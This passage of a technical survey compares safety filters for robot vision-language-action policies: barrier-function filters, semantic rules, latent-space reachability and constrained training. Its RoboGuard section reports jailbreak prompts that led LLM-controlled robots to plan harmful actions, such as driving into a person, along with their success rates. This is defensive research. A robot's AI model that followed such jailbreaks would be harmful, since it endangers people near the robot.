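| Stationary | Completed without a collision | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving | Episodes with a collision | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Moving | Completed without a collision | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

The reported 43% gain refers to a difference of about 44 percentage points in collisions with moving obstacles. Much of this difference may come from tracking the obstacles, which the stand-in could not do, rather than from reading the attention. KNOWS did slightly worse with stationary obstacles, where tracking matters less.

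Using the policy's attention also makes the filter's errors depend on the policy's errors. If a VLA instructed to pick up a bowl mistakes a wine glass for the bowl and reaches for it, its attention is probably on the glass. KNOWS would then remove the glass from the list of obstacles just when the robot is about to knock it over. The vision-language model in AEGIS can also make mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same one at the same moment.

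Park and colleagues' data show that the attention signal is weaker when the policy is about to fail. They compared 44 successful and 36 failed episodes of long tasks. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the successful episode had denser early attention on the target 89% of the time. Weak attention can make KNOWS treat the target as an obstacle, which is safe but may prevent the robot from finishing. Weak attention could also serve as an early warning of failure.

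Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. They tested KNOWS only in simulation, and, like AEGIS, it protects only the hand.

### The forearm and the moving glass

A robot's gripper can miss a glass that its forearm then knocks over. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter tracks the hazard with optical flow, which estimates movement from how small patches of the image shift. This takes much less computation than detecting the hazard again.

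In simulations with mostly moving hazards, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share completed without one from 29.4% to 50.4%. In tests on a small real robot arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 16 episodes, the true contact rate when using the filter could be from about 4% to 46%.

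Agarwal and Raghunathan state that their barrier conditions guarantee the arm's safety only if the hazard is stationary, its position and shape are known exactly, and the controller can correct the command continuously. None of these assumptions holds in their moving-hazard tests, so they treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. For example, the filter updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second and has no term for the 1.25 cm that a glass moving at 5 cm/s travels between updates. If no command satisfies all five conditions, the filter executes the VLA's original command and logs the event. An emergency stop, as in KNOWS, seems a better choice for most arms.

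The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. *VLPSA* (2026) aims for full-body safety. The main obstacle to covering more of the arm is that the VLA commands only the hand and a separate controller moves the joints, so the filter has to predict what that controller will do. Computing time is a lesser obstacle, since the filter in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) can handle hundreds of constraints at once.

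### Safe but stuck

Like the drone with an obstacle straight ahead, an arm that always takes the nearest safe command can get stuck in front of an obstacle. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle and back to the task. This preference only influences the choice among safe commands, so the barrier condition remains a strict requirement.

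*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead applies the barrier condition to a whole chunk of a VLA's actions and corrects them together, so that the correction can account for the later ones. In its real-world example, the arm detours around a bottle and completes the task. However, the filter's general form includes a slack variable, which lets actions violate the condition at a penalty.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies constraints while the VLA is generating an action instead of correcting the finished one. On SafeLIBERO's Object suite, the method avoids collisions in an average of 84% of episodes, compared with 74.8% for AEGIS. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because in one scenario its episodes last 484 steps on average, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped every episode in that suite after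 300. The AEGIS averages in the paper also match the published ones, which suggests that English and colleagues copied them instead of running AEGIS under the new time limit.

### Carrying water over a laptop

All these filters prevent collisions, which are geometric hazards because a map of the scene's shapes is enough to identify them. A robot that carries a cup of water over a laptop doesn't collide with anything, but it may ruin the laptop. The same movement with a dry sponge is harmless. This is a semantic hazard because it depends on what the objects are.

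*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns such rules into barrier functions. The system first builds a labelled three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images with depth measurements. It then asks a large language model (LLM) questions about the held object and each object in the scene, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. It asks each question several times and takes the majority answer.

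For "not above the laptop", the program copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points, forming a forbidden column over the laptop. A function g equals 1 on the column's surface and is less than 1 inside, so the barrier function is h = g − 1.

The language model can also specify caution near an object, in which case the filter makes the hand approach more slowly. In one demonstration, this lowers the limit on how fast h may fall from h² to h²/4. Suppose the column extends 20 cm to either side of its centre, and g = (d/20 cm)², where d is the hand's distance from the centre. A hand 30 cm from the centre could normally approach at up to about 10 cm/s, but under caution at up to 2.6 cm/s.

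A third kind of rule is meant to keep the cup upright. Brunke and colleagues implement it as a penalty on rotation, because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted command. The penalty reduced the hand's median rotation speed by about 75%, but the filter doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright.

The researchers tested the semantic filter on a real arm steered by a person, in scenes where nothing moved by itself. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one rule in 11% to 70% of time steps across eight combinations of scenes and held objects. A filter for geometric hazards alone reduced this to between 0% and 65%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero in all eight. The researchers also used the semantic filter with learned policies in a kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

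The system violated none of the rules, but it had generated them itself, so this result doesn't show that the rules were right. Brunke and colleagues checked that separately, using more than 50 known constraints. The language model found 99% of these, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. Unneeded constraints are safer than missing ones, though they will make the robot avoid some harmless movements. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so accuracy may be lower in an unfamiliar home.

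### RoboGuard

The same idea can work at the level of plans. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which protects robots whose language model writes a plan out of ready-made functions, such as "go to region 2", while other software handles the motor commands. The paper mainly considers the threat of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

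The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's prompt, applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, the notation that Alshiekh and colleagues use for their shields. If a person is standing in region 2, for example, a constraint may forbid the robot from entering that region. A program then checks the proposed plan step by step and replaces it if it breaks a constraint.

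Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final plan always obeys the constraints it generates. They don't prove that these constraints express what the designer meant, and they assume that the map is accurate. In one test, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. It blocked the collision only once the robot had detected someone and added them to the map. RoboGuard would not have protected a person whom the perception system missed.

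In simulation, the strongest jailbreak prepared in advance produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker with full access to the internal states of RoboGuard and the map succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. The robot still completed all harmless tasks. Most of the remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, for example when the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, the attack success rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

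In a test of 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, the same kind of jailbreak always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it. With so few prompts, this result is still compatible with a true jailbreak success rate of up to about 8% with RoboGuard. Checking plans also can't replace a motion filter, because a plan to enter an empty region may satisfy every constraint even if the robot drives too fast to stop for someone who walks in.

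### Filters computed in a learned representation

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as distances or forbidden regions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom. If it pulls too quickly, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none have fallen out yet. The robot is then like a car too close to a wall to stop, except that nobody has a simple formula for how sweets move in a bag.

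The researchers replace the dynamics model with a world model trained on recorded images and actions. One part compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state z′ after an action a. A second network, trained on labelled images of safe and failed situations, replaces the list of unsafe states. Its output ℓ(z) is negative for a failure, such as spilt sweets. A learning algorithm then approximates the value function

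V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest average V(z′) that any action can achieve

The method uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with learned parts. If the safety value V is positive, the robot's normal policy stays in control. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value. The method computes this policy from simulated runs in a world model, so learning it doesn't require more real failures, such as spilled sweets.

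The average in the formula makes the filter less cautious than one that assumes the worst disturbance. Suppose an action leads to V = 1 with 90% probability and to V = −1 with 10% probability. The average is 0.8, so the filter would count the action as safe despite a 10% chance that failure becomes unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use a more cautious measure instead.

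In simulation, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements before the sweets spilled, and it also worked with bags and backgrounds of different colours. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value function would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. Those data also have to include failures or near-failures, and collecting them would be unacceptable if the failure were an injury. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards letting people state the constraint in words.

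### What each guarantee covers

| System | Proved | Assumed | Measured | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The hand never touches the obstacle | The filter has the right obstacle, fully enclosed | 68.9% of episodes without a collision | Yes, without rates |
| KNOWS | No formal certificate | Attention indicates the right target; tracking is accurate | Collisions in 26.9% of episodes with moving obstacles | No |
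| Multi-link filter | The guarded parts avoid a stationary hazard | Exact positions and shapes; continuous control | Collisions in 27.3% of episodes | Yes, contact in 3 of 16 episodes |
| Semantic filter | The hand stays out of forbidden regions | Correct map and rules; static scene | No violations of its own rules | Yes |
| RoboGuard | The plan obeys the generated constraints | Accurate map; constraints that match the designer's intent | 2.3% of prepared jailbreaks succeeded | Yes |
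| Latent filter | Nothing about the physical robot | World model and classifier are accurate where the robot goes | 63.6% fewer failures | Yes |

The proofs that exist start from a hazard that a network has identified or a rule that a network has written. None of the guarantees includes an error margin like that of a measurement-robust barrier function, though Agarwal and Raghunathan say such margins could strengthen theirs.

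### Training the policy under constraints

Instead of correcting a VLA's commands, an engineer can train the VLA to avoid hazards. The best-known method, SafeVLA (2025), uses reinforcement learning with a constraint on safety costs. In the standard form of such a problem, the algorithm looks for a policy that

maximises the expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

The cost might be 1 for each collision. The usual technique multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight while the average cost exceeds the limit.

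The constraint applies to the average, so it doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per run, a policy that knocks over a glass in one run out of ten meets it exactly. Even this average holds only for situations like those in training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) points out that such soft penalties often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. Despite its name, ShieldVLA is also a training method. It learns a Hamilton-Jacobi value function from images and uses it to train the policy to earn reward where the robot is safe and to recover where it is close to failure. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video world model during training to predict the safety costs of actions before the robot takes them.

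Unlike filtering, training adds no computation while the robot operates, and it can teach the policy to keep away from a hazard long before a filter would intervene. But training requires examples of the hazard, whereas a filter can protect an object that someone names just before the task begins, even if the policy has never encountered one like it.

An engineer can use both, but a filter can push the arm into positions that the policy has not learned to handle, as AEGIS did in the long tasks. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) therefore trains the VLA on more diverse demonstrations, so that the positions it reaches after a correction are more familiar.
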